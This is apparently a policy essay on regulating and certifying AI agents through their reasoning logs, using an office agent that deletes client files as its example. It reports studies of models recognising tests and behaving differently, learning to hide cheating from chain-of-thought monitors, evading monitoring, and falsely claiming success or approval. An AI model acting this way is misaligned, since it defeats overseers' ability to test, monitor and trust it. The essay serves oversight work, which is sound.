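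In *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, Giancarlo (2016) acknowledged that the CFTC could already get code with a subpoena. He objected that a special call took away the owner's chance to contest the scope, timing and manner of the demand. He argued that it wouldn't save time either, since a special call and a subpoena both needed a vote. He also wanted the rule to include firm safeguards, such as returning the code after the review, and cited a breach at another federal agency that had exposed 21.5 million personnel records.

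In 2020 the CFTC voted three to two to drop the plan. Its *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) also rules out future proposals to make firms disclose source code without a subpoena. Rostin Behnam, who voted against the withdrawal, argued that objections to a few ideas didn't justify dropping the rest.

The lost provisions included the duty to keep records, which had been much less controversial than the access rules. Two investment-fund associations had supported keeping the code. Lawmakers who want AI developers to keep reasoning logs could therefore pass that duty first and settle access separately, with a chance for developers to object before an independent judge.

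The CFTC's plan also had a gap, because it required firms to keep only the records they already produced in the ordinary course of business. Under such a rule, a developer that never stored its model's reasoning would have nothing to keep. The gap would matter more for AI because engineers can often rerun old source code to see what it did, but rerunning a language model may produce different reasoning, so nobody can reliably recreate a lost log.

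The plan also made trading firms responsible for producing their software suppliers' code, which many of the firms had never been able to see. The office would be in the same position if a regulator ordered it to produce reasoning that only its supplier could decrypt.

### Four ways to read a secret log

An inspector with a right to see the reasoning still needs a way to do so without exposing secrets. Each arrangement discussed in this section leaves something the inspector can't check.

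| Arrangement | What protects the secrets | What the inspector must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection on the developer's premises | The logs never leave the developer's computers | That the logs on those computers are complete and unaltered |
| Queries run by the developer | The inspector sees only the results | That the developer ran the right query on all the logs |
| Redacted extracts | The developer removes sensitive passages first | That the extracts are typical and the missing words don't change their meaning |
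| Sealed logs kept for a fixed time | Nobody reads them unless something goes wrong | That the developer sealed the real reasoning, and all of it |

Inspectors usually learn the most on site, where they can read the raw text in context. The AI Act already requires a version of on-site inspection for police, immigration and asylum authorities that are themselves providers of certain high-risk AI systems. Their technical documentation stays on their premises, and only inspectors with security clearance may see it or obtain a copy. At an AI company, inspectors would need to bring their own search software, since nobody can read thousands of long chains of thought unaided.

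Queries run by the developer expose less, and an inspector can partly check them. The inspector could open an ordinary customer account, send the agent 50 requests to delete dummy files, and later ask the developer to find every deletion in that period. If the developer had lost 5% of its logs at random, the chance of all 50 turning up would be only about 8%. But this wouldn't catch a developer that removed only the damaging logs, because the test requests would probably not be among them.

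Redacting the reasoning before the inspector reads it is the weakest arrangement, because a few missing words can reverse the meaning of a chain of thought. An extract might show the agent noting that nobody has approved a deletion, then a black bar, then the deletion. The bar could hide a client's name or the agent's excuse for going ahead. Following the Court of Justice would be safer: let the inspector read everything, then decide what others may see. METR's agreement with Anthropic is closer to this, since it allows redactions in what METR publishes.

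To seal a log, the developer would encrypt it as the agent works and send an outside body a signature of it each day, like the signatures that gambling regulators use for slot machines. The signature would reveal almost nothing about the text, but it would show if the developer rewrote the log after an incident. The developer could still clean up the log before sealing it, so inspectors would occasionally need to watch the system write its logs. For a model that uses latent reasoning, as ALCA does, the log would have to include the latent states and the matching version of the decoder.

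### After the agent deletes a file

Suppose the office agent permanently deletes a former client's file in March, and nobody notices until the client asks for it in November. If the supplier kept reasoning for only 30 days, the inspector would have the command that deleted the file but no record of the check. A workable rule might look like this:

| Log | How long to keep it | Who may open it |
|---|---|---|
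| The request, the agent's instructions and the commands it ran | Five years | The office, and an inspector on request |
| The model version, its settings and any changes to them | Five years | The supplier, and an inspector on request |
| The chain of thought before each permanent deletion | Two years, sealed | An inspector who gives reasons, or the supplier with a record of each opening |
| All other chains of thought | 90 days, sealed | Nobody, unless someone reports an incident |

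The five-year period comes from the CFTC's plan. The shorter periods balance the time it may take to discover a loss against the privacy risk of keeping the text. Once someone reports an incident, the office and the supplier should keep every related log until the investigation and any dispute are over.

OpenAI and Anthropic can already return reasoning to their customers as encrypted blocks, so the office could save each block while the supplier kept the key. The office might lose a block but couldn't read or rewrite it, and the supplier couldn't alter the office's copy. But these blocks are meant for continuing a conversation, so suppliers would have to commit to keeping old keys for as long as the office keeps the logs.

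Keeping the reasoning can also undermine a deletion. If the client had asked the office to erase the file, a chain of thought that quotes the file would preserve part of it. The agent could refer to files by number, but a model that writes freely will sometimes quote them anyway. The supplier could also encrypt each client's logs with a separate key and destroy the key when the retention period ends.

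An inspector would need more than the log of the failed deletion, since one log can't show whether the agent often skips its check. The inspector might also request logs of 200 other permanent deletions by the same model version. Under a rule like Article 78, the inspector would have to explain why this comparison is strictly necessary.

The supplier should hand over the logs first and argue about secrecy afterwards. *CHAPTER IX*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of part of the AI Act, requires authorities to act within seven days of being notified of a serious incident involving a high-risk system. The office agent probably isn't high-risk, but no investigation could move that fast if it had to wait for a trade secrets dispute to be settled.

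The client should get a short explanation of who asked for the deletion, what the agent checked and what would have stopped it. The client doesn't need the log itself, which may mention other clients. In a lawsuit, the courts' own disclosure rules would apply.

The supplier will want to read the log quickly to fix the fault, which is reasonable as long as the system records the access. If the log is missing, the inspector can't tell whether the agent skipped the check or the supplier lost the evidence. A certifier should treat either as a failure, because otherwise a supplier with something to hide would benefit from losing its logs.

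## What evidence would a certifier need?

A certifier has to decide before the office agent handles real records, whereas an inspector reads logs after something has gone wrong. The certifier's decision also covers every office that buys the agent, so a good test score isn't enough. The certifier also needs an exact claim to test, proof that the agent's safety check causes its good behaviour, records of the agent's training, proof that offices run the tested version, rules for updates, and monitoring once the agent is in use.

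### A claim that a test could disprove

"The agent handles deletions safely" is too vague to certify, because no test result could disprove it. The supplier could instead claim that version 4.2 of the agent, with reasoning switched on and only the listed tools connected, permanently deletes client records in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests that nobody with authority has approved. The supplier could also claim that the agent leaves the records alone because its check finds no approval. The certificate should state the two claims separately, because the evidence might support the first and not the second.

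The supplier also has to say which requests its failure rate covers. Suppose, as before, that one request in a thousand asks for a permanent deletion that nobody has approved. If the supplier divided failures by all requests, it could report a rate below 1 in 10,000 even if the agent got almost one in ten of the dangerous requests wrong.

If the mechanism failed on 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests, an office that receives one such request a day would lose records about once in 27 years, but 10,000 such offices would together lose records about once a day.

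The conditions of use should specify anything that could change the result, such as the languages employees write in, how long a task may run, and who may edit the agent's instructions. They should also exclude deliberate attacks, because a failure rate averaged over ordinary requests doesn't show how often the agent would fail when someone is searching for wording that fools it. The certifier would have to test resistance to attack separately.

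### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose the certifier sends the agent n unapproved deletion requests and it deletes nothing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The certifier wants the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a safety mechanism passes n tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To get the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the certifier needs 30,000 tests without a failure.

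The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and represent the requests the agent will get in real offices. It also assumes that the agent stays the same throughout and that the tester notices every failure. The tests can easily fail to be independent. If the certifier writes 300 situations and rewords each one 100 times, it has 30,000 tests, but the agent may treat all the rewordings of a situation alike. In the worst case, the 30,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 300 independent ones, and the bound is 1 in 100.

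Requiring a test run with no failures is also hard on the supplier. An agent that fails once in 30,000 requests fails a third as often as the claim allows, yet it would pass only 37% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to fail no more than once in about 600,000 requests. The certifier could allow one failure, but it would then need about 47,000 tests to support the same claim. It would also have to choose that rule before testing began.

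The certifier needs to know about every attempt, because otherwise a supplier could keep submitting versions until one passed by luck. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure, so a supplier that submitted 14 such versions would have about an even chance of getting at least one through.

### Where testing runs out

Aviation engineers reached the limits of this method decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software that may fail at most about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

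They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote on each result. In theory, this greatly reduces the failure rate if the versions fail independently. But confirming that they do would take about as much testing as before.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If testers know only that a program has run for a certain time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. If the only evidence about the office agent were 30,000 tests without a failure, there would be a roughly even chance of at least one wrongful deletion in the next 30,000 dangerous requests.

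The office agent's target failure rate is high enough to check by testing. For an AI model whose failure could kill many people, a certifier might want a rate thousands of times lower, which no realistic number of tests could show. The extra confidence would have to come from other measures, such as limiting what the model can do when it fails.

### When the agent recognises the test

The rule of three treats a test as a sample of real behaviour, an assumption that is getting weaker. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), one of the year's main developments is that models more often distinguish tests from real use. The report concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder.

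A model can start writing that it is being tested without anyone training it to do so. In March 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research traced this habit through part of o3's training, before any safety training, by giving intermediate versions of the model alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The share of samples in which o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this stage of training contained no tasks of that kind. On tests of ability, that share stayed at zero.

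The researchers also counted a broader habit they call metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone outside the task's story might grade or watch the model. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test. The model developed its own terms for it, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", and the researchers had to read a lot of text by hand to work out what these meant. A certifier who searched the office agent's reasoning for the word "test" would miss much of the metagaming.

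Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that, within a few months, Chinese models went from showing almost no evaluation awareness to showing nearly as much as American models. Recognising a test can also make a measurement of ability invalid. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

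Figures for newer models are hard to compare because Anthropic and Apollo Research measure awareness of being tested differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how clearly the awareness led to a particular choice. Apollo Research instead looks for awareness in what the model writes. Forkast reports that Apollo found it in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may recognise fewer tests, or it may mention them less often.

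### Does recognition make a model behave better?

OpenAI's latest comparison suggests that models do not behave best when they think someone is watching. But O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models can adjust their answers in tests to seem safer or less capable than they are.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models' decisions in tests with comparable decisions in real use. Each decision came during a long task, when the agent ran into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about what the test was for.

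In a further experiment, Hsu and Arnesen told a model that it was being evaluated, and its results didn't change significantly. It did substantially better when they told it the test's true objective and substantially worse when they gave it a false one. Similarly, an office agent that treats a test as a measure of how quickly it can clear a folder might ignore a warning that it would obey in a real office.

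*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that found the more familiar effect, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting but forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single task.

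These findings may be compatible, because the added line announced a test and also mentioned behaviour, which hints at the objective. Either way, a certifier can't assume that recognising a test makes every model look safer than it is. The certifier has to measure the effect for each model, and cheema complains that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 gives almost no information about the effect's size or direction.

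### Correcting the failure rate

Suppose the office agent passes 30,000 tests but recognises 80% of them as tests. A cautious certifier would discard those, assuming the agent never fails a test it recognises. That leaves 6,000 tests and weakens the bound from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. To get back to 1 in 10,000, the certifier would need 150,000 tests.

Discarding them wastes evidence if recognition has only a moderate effect. Let k be the agent's failure rate when it recognises a test, divided by its rate when it doesn't. The effective number of tests is then

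n_eff = n_u + k·n_r

where n_u is the number of tests the agent didn't recognise and n_r the number it did. The bound becomes 3/n_eff.

| Effect of recognising a test | k | Effective tests out of 30,000 | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Prevents a quarter of failures | 0.75 | 24,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Prevents four-fifths of failures | 0.2 | 10,800 | 1 in 3,600 |
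| Prevents all failures | 0 | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The second row matches what happened to o3 when researchers inserted remarks about being tested, and the third is close to peralice's result for Fable 5.2. If the agent behaves worse when it recognises a test, as OpenAI's models seem to when they misjudge the test's purpose, k is above 1 and the tests are stricter than real life.

The correction treats real requests like tests the agent didn't recognise, which seems fair, since OpenAI's reviewers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of the internal coding conversations they sampled. It also assumes that the certifier can tell which tests the agent recognised. If the agent silently recognised half of the 6,000 it seemed to miss, the worst case worsens to 1 in 1,000. Those 6,000 may also be mostly dull requests, since an agent probably finds dramatic ones the most suspicious.

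Evaluators have several ways to measure k or reduce the problem. They can tell the model the test's objective, correctly or incorrectly, and see how much the results change, as Hsu and Arnesen did. They can also reverse the incentive. In one test from the March study, the researchers told o3 that a score above a certain threshold would block its release, and its awareness of the test grew during training. It did not grow when they told o3 that a score below the threshold would block release. This suggests that o3 was responding to what it could lose from the test.

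With white-box access, evaluators can suppress the internal signal itself, as Anthropic has done. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card, which reports that suppressing random signals had a much smaller effect on misaligned behaviour than suppressing the internal signal did. This makes it less likely that the intervention simply damaged the model.

The most direct remedy is to compare tests with real use. OpenAI has started to track the gap between the two. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, discusses evaluation awareness as part of the question of whether results from fixed tests hold outside them. OpenAI combines those tests with monitoring during training and deployment, simulations of deployment, and audits in which investigators try to provoke bad behaviour, and the paper describes the limits of each approach. A certifier could adopt the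 same mix, but someone other than the developer would need to choose the real cases for comparison.

### With the check and without it

Clean test results support the claim about the agent's behaviour. To support the claim that the check causes that behaviour, the certifier has to compare the agent with a version whose check doesn't work. The certifier could create that version by editing the agent's conclusion about authorisation or patching its internal states.

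The certifier should make this comparison on requests that an agent without a check often gets wrong, because the agent would get easy requests right either way. Suppose that on 1,000 such requests the agent makes 40 wrongful deletions with the check disabled and one with it working. The check then accounts for nearly all of the difference, and a few hundred requests would have been enough to show it. If the agent makes one wrongful deletion in each version, the check is doing nothing, even though the agent behaves well.

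A check is hard to disable completely without affecting the agent's other abilities. Switching off the agent's reasoning makes it worse at everything else and does not reliably remove the check. Schulz (2025) points out in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* that a model without a chain of thought can reason in its reply to the user. The office agent, for example, might write "Let me see who approved this" in the chat window and carry out its check there. A model can also use the extra computation that meaningless filler text provides.

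The supplier could also provide the version of the model from just before safety training, and the certifier could run both versions on the same requests. This would show that the training works, but not that the written check is the reason, because safety training changes more than one behavior.

### What training rewarded

A model's test results can improve without the model becoming safer. One test in the March study puts a model under pressure to falsify a log. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, its rate of misaligned actions in this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and its rate of metagaming, or reasoning about being graded, fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about being graded. OpenAI said it was still working on a way to tell which had happened.

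Another test shows that safety training doesn't always help. When high scores would lead to restrictions on the model, o3's rate of misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8% over the same period, and metagaming more than doubled.

After assessing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) concluded that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. So a certifier needs to know how the supplier obtained a clean result. It would ask whether anything in training penalised the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought, whether the tests or close copies of them were in the training data, and what instructions the graders followed. METR's assessment lists avoiding training against the chain of thought alongside internal monitoring and shared information about incidents.

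A certifier should look closely at the graders' instructions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured what graders prefer over what users had asked for during reinforcement learning. If the office agent's grader rewarded polite refusals, the agent may ask for permission because refusals score well, and may stop asking when a request doesn't resemble those in its training.

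Outsiders are only beginning to see such records. In the pilot, six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert controls and whether anyone could detect the reasoning involved. OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, which would help a certifier judge how much to rely on it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. A certifier would want such a review before reusing a supplier's test results.

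Records can't settle everything. Nobody rewarded o3 for recognising alignment tests, at least not deliberately, and it learned to do so anyway.

### Is the office running the model that passed?

All of this evidence concerns one particular file of weights. A certifier could calculate a hash of the model, the same kind of signature that gambling inspectors use for slot machines, and print it on the certificate.

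The certifier should hash the agent's instructions, its reasoning setting, the tools it can use and the program that runs it, as well as the weights, because all of these affect its behaviour. Suppliers often compress a model's weights to run it more cheaply, which can slightly change what it does. The compressed version has a different hash and needs its own tests.

A hash can't show which file answered a particular request. The supplier could keep the certified model on one server and send the office's requests to a cheaper one. Secure hardware can close this gap through remote attestation, which works roughly as follows:

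1. The office's software sends the supplier's server a random number that it has never used before.
2. A protected part of the server's processor calculates a hash of the software and model that the server has loaded.
3. The processor signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that its manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The office's software confirms with the manufacturer's public key that the signature is genuine, then compares the hash with the one on the certificate.

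The random number prevents the supplier from reusing an old, valid reply. Apple has used a similar system since 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from iPhones on Apple's servers. Apple publishes hashes of the software on those servers, and a phone sends data only to a server that proves it is running published software.

Attestation requires the certifier to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers with physical access to servers have also extracted secret keys from several such chips, and the supplier usually controls the building where the servers are kept. The certifier would also have to check that the loaded software really sends every request to the certified model. Still, a supplier would have to tamper with hardware to cheat, which is much harder to do, and to explain afterwards, than changing a setting.

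### After an update

If the hash changes, the certificate no longer matches the agent. Requiring 30,000 new tests every time somebody corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions would be excessive, and suppliers would respond by putting off repairs. The certifier could match the new evidence to the change:

| Change | What the certifier could require |
|---|---|
| The office adds a manager to the list of people who may approve deletions | A log entry |
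| The supplier rewrites the agent's instructions | A short set of difficult tests |
| The supplier lowers the reasoning setting | The difficult tests, and a new comparison with and without the check |
| The supplier connects a tool that can delete other kinds of record | A revised claim, and tests that use the new tool |
| The supplier trains the model further | The full series of tests, and a new measurement of how recognising a test affects the agent |
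| The supplier replaces the model | A new certificate |

The short set has to be difficult so that the certifier can detect a change with fewer tests. Suppose an update doubles the rate of wrongful deletions on ordinary tests from 0.1% to 0.2%. The certifier would need about 23,500 tests of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the tests were so hard that the old version failed 10% of the time and the new one 20%, about 200 of each would give the same chance. Hard tests can't show how often the agent will fail in a real office.

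Further training requires the full series of tests because its side effects are unpredictable. For example, extra training on coding weakened o4-mini's safety rules. Models can also behave differently after a small version change. One line about a benchmark barely changed how much Fable 5.1 cheated but cut Fable 5.2's cheating by four-fifths, so a correction calculated for Fable 5.1 would have been badly wrong for Fable 5.2.

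A certifier should also check whether the agent's reasoning has become harder to read. OpenAI has made this easier for its own models by adding results from its full set of monitorability tests to the system cards of several earlier models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking. It has also released test data and code, so other developers could report comparable figures, although some tests rely on private or restricted data.

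### Watching the agent at work

Real use soon provides more evidence than any laboratory can. If 10,000 offices each receive one unapproved deletion request a day, there will be 30,000 real cases in three days, and the agent will have little reason to think they are tests.

Failures are hard to notice. If monitoring catches only half of the wrongful deletions, a clean record in 30,000 cases supports the same bound on the failure rate as a clean record in 15,000 cases where every failure would be caught, which is 1 in 5,000. Agents can also make failures harder to see. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of sessions and severe cases of misreporting success in about another 2%. Some agents merged changes into a project's main code without authorisation or falsely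 claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. A monitor that only checked whether an office agent had mentioned an approval would miss an invented one, so the monitor should look up the approval to confirm that it exists.

Developers have begun to build monitoring in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that starts with probes that read a model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation. People respond to what these find. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits samples of current traffic. A certifier would need the results of those tests because the number of alarms alone doesn't show what share of failures the monitor misses.

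The certifier should write into the certificate how many failures will suspend it. A mechanism at the certified limit of 1 wrongful deletion in 10,000 cases would average three in 30,000 real cases. Eight or more would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so eight would be a reasonable threshold for suspension.

That rule depends on suppliers reporting what they find. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment, and came with six reports from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary. For a certificate, the supplier would have to report every confirmed wrongful deletion within a fixed time, because otherwise it could keep its certificate by withholding failures.

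### Joining the evidence in a safety case

Good evidence can still leave a gap. For instance, excellent tests may apply to a version that no office uses. In a safety case, the supplier has to write down how each piece of evidence supports the conclusion and what it assumes, so a reviewer can see which parts of the argument fail if an assumption is false.

Schulz describes four kinds of argument for the safety of an AI system, each harder to make than the one before:

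- Inability: the system can't cause the harm.
- Control: the system could try, but something would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause the harm but reliably chooses not to.
- Deference: another AI system, which people have reason to trust, vouches for it.

His roadmap combines the first two. The developer first shows that a model can't carry out a dangerous plan without its chain of thought, for instance that it couldn't copy itself to an outside server without writing down the steps. The developer then shows that a monitor would catch those steps. The argument requires only that dangerous reasoning can't happen without appearing in the text, so the chain of thought needn't be fully faithful.

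Schulz acknowledges a possible critical weakness in the roadmap. When testers check whether a model can disguise its reasoning in the text, it might pretend that it can't. Schulz also argues that the control argument fails if any prompt could teach a deployed model to hide its reasoning from the monitor. The first half of the roadmap's argument has become harder to make since 2025, because newer models such as GPT-6 Astra can do much more without written reasoning.

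For the office agent, the first half fails because deleting a folder takes no written planning. The supplier's second claim, that the agent could delete the records but reliably checks first, is about trustworthiness, the third and harder kind. The supplier would discover this early by preparing a safety case, and might then choose an easier argument. It could remove the agent's permission to delete anything permanently, or have a filter hold each permanent deletion for a day until a person confirms it.

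A supplier might combine the check with the filter and multiply their failure rates. If the check fails once in 2,000 dangerous requests and the filter once in 100, the supplier could claim a combined rate of 1 in 200,000. Butler and Finelli's objection applies here because the two may fail on the same requests. For example, a routine-looking request may lead both the agent and the person confirming it to assume that a backup exists. The certifier should test the check and the filter together before accepting the multiplied figure.

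Developers have started to use safety cases in their own decisions. OpenAI introduced them in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A certifier could examine the safety case at these two points. But the developer both writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough. For certification, an outside reviewer would have to make that decision, and should have the time and access to build the best case against the developer's conclusion.

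The table sets out what such a reviewer would find for the office agent at the end of 2026.

| Claim | Evidence | Available today? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 unapproved requests lead to a permanent deletion | 30,000 varied, clean tests | Yes | The tests may not resemble real requests |
| The test results predict behaviour in offices | Comparisons with real use, and measurements of how recognising a test affects the agent | Partly | The effect differs between models and can go either way |
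| The check causes the agent to hold back | Tests with the check working and disabled | Only with the supplier's help, and without a standard method | Disabling the check changes other things too |
| Training didn't merely teach the agent to look safe | Records of rewards, graders' instructions and training data | Partly, where a developer admits outsiders | Models learn habits that nobody meant to reward |
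| Offices run the version that passed | Hashes and remote attestation | Yes, if the supplier's servers support it | The supplier controls the hardware |
| The certificate still holds after an update | New tests matched to the change | The tests exist, but agreed rules don't | A small change can have large effects |
| Failures in use come to light | Monitoring, audits and compulsory reports | Monitoring yes, compulsory reports to a certifier no | The monitor misses some failures |
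| Together, the evidence supports the certificate | A safety case that outsiders review | In early forms, mostly inside companies | Reviewers have to rely on judgement |

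## Should the law require reasoning to stay readable?

If certification depends on how a model's reasoning reads, the developer has a motive to make the reasoning look safe. Suppose the office agent fails certification because it sometimes writes "Nobody will miss this file, so I won't ask" before a deletion. The supplier could train the agent to ask. It could also penalise the sentence until the agent stops writing it, which is probably easier. A certifier who looked only at the text would see the same improvement either way.

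Leaving reasoning unregulated is also risky, because a developer that finds a cheaper or more capable design without readable reasoning has a commercial reason to adopt it. If it did, certifiers would lose the text altogether. A law would have to keep the text available without giving developers more reason to polish it.

### When training punishes bad thoughts

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed the danger in March 2025. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, while another model read its chain of thought. The model often wrote that it was going to cheat. When the researchers penalised it for such thoughts, it learned to hide the intention and went on cheating. Davies and Bearman (2026) write in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that such penalties push models to hide bad intentions instead of changing what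 they do.

The experiment used programming tasks and a direct penalty, so it doesn't show how much harm a weak or occasional penalty would do. Korbak and colleagues wrote in their 2025 paper that researchers still didn't know what kinds and amounts of pressure were safe.

In a later experiment, reported in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, researchers trained a small open model to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor. They then picked a version that often failed hidden tests but concealed this in its reasoning. The monitor caught 1.4% of that version's cheating. Because the researchers chose it for its concealment, the figure is weak evidence of how often such models arise, but a certifier who relied on that monitor would have missed almost all of its cheating.

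### Reasoning graded by accident

Developers can accidentally reward or penalise a model for what its reasoning contains. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and some science and maths. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic didn't know how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it could plausibly have affected the model's ability to keep secrets.

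Anthropic's August risk report gave new estimates for more models. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company admitted finding more such leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them.

OpenAI had the same problem. It built a system to detect graders that could see the model's reasoning, ran it on past training, and found that such a grader had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts at tasks. Even well-informed outsiders couldn't tell this had happened before OpenAI disclosed it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake.

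Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested an audit in which someone reads 100 random samples of exactly what the grader received. If a share p of episodes exposed the reasoning to the grader, the chance that the samples include at least one such episode is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

| Model | Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April estimate | About 8% | Over 99.9% |
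| Claude Mythos Preview, August estimate | 5.1% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, August estimate | 0.2% | 18% |

The audit would almost certainly have exposed the largest leak but probably missed the smallest. For small leaks, Redwood Research proposes an automated test that changes only the chain of thought and checks whether the reward changes. It guesses that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. A legal duty to run such checks and keep the results would therefore take a large developer very little work.

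### Did the accidents do damage?

According to thezvi's reading of the August report, Anthropic believes the leaks made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor, but it saw no sign that the model's reasoning had become less faithful. The effect showed up in tests where a model has to complete a secret task without a monitor noticing.

OpenAI concluded that serious damage to its models was unlikely, because seeing the reasoning had made no easily measurable difference to the grader's scores and the models' monitorability scores had stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed, and estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused.

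The remaining concern is that the model could learn to stop making rare statements, such as mentions of a dangerous goal, while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. Suppose it mentioned such a goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those. That would be about 15 attempts in every million (the review's figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake). Whether so few examples are enough to teach the model this depends on how much training it had, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons.

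Redwood Research also judged that OpenAI's post would not convince a reader who assumed the company had picked its evidence to reassure people. A certifier has to read a supplier's evidence with roughly the same suspicion. It would need the supplier to disclose the scale of the training, in confidence, before it could accept that an accident had done no harm.

### Pressure that a ban would miss

A law could forbid developers from showing graders the chain of thought. That would stop the most direct pressure on the reasoning, but the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training on one can change the other. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports toy experiments that penalised models only for what they wrote in their answers. When a model lost reward for admitting in its answer that it had cheated, the admission also disappeared from its reasoning. If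 the office agent's supplier penalised replies that admit to an unapproved deletion, the agent might stop mentioning the missing approval in its reasoning as well as its replies.

Other causes are even less obvious. Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones, and the oldest in that line had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as another cause. Even a routine technical setting may matter. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of UK AISI, compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat despite instructions not to. One run included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its starting point. Only the model trained with the penalty produced reasoning that didn't match its cheating. Two runs can't establish a rule,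 but they suggest that a complete list of forbidden practices would be hard to write.

A ban on grading reasoning is still worth having, because an inspector can check whether developers comply. A law against everything that might make reasoning less informative would ban most of what developers do to train a model.

### The same text as mechanism and evidence

Deliberative alignment deliberately shapes a model's reasoning, and industry norms do not rule this out. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers not to train chains of thought to "look nice", other things being equal, but accepts that direct supervision of reasoning might be right even if it makes monitoring harder. Korbak and colleagues also say that a developer might accept a small loss of monitorability for a large gain in safety.

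Teaching the office agent to consider who approved a deletion is fine, but the more thoroughly the supplier trains this check, the less its appearance in the text proves.

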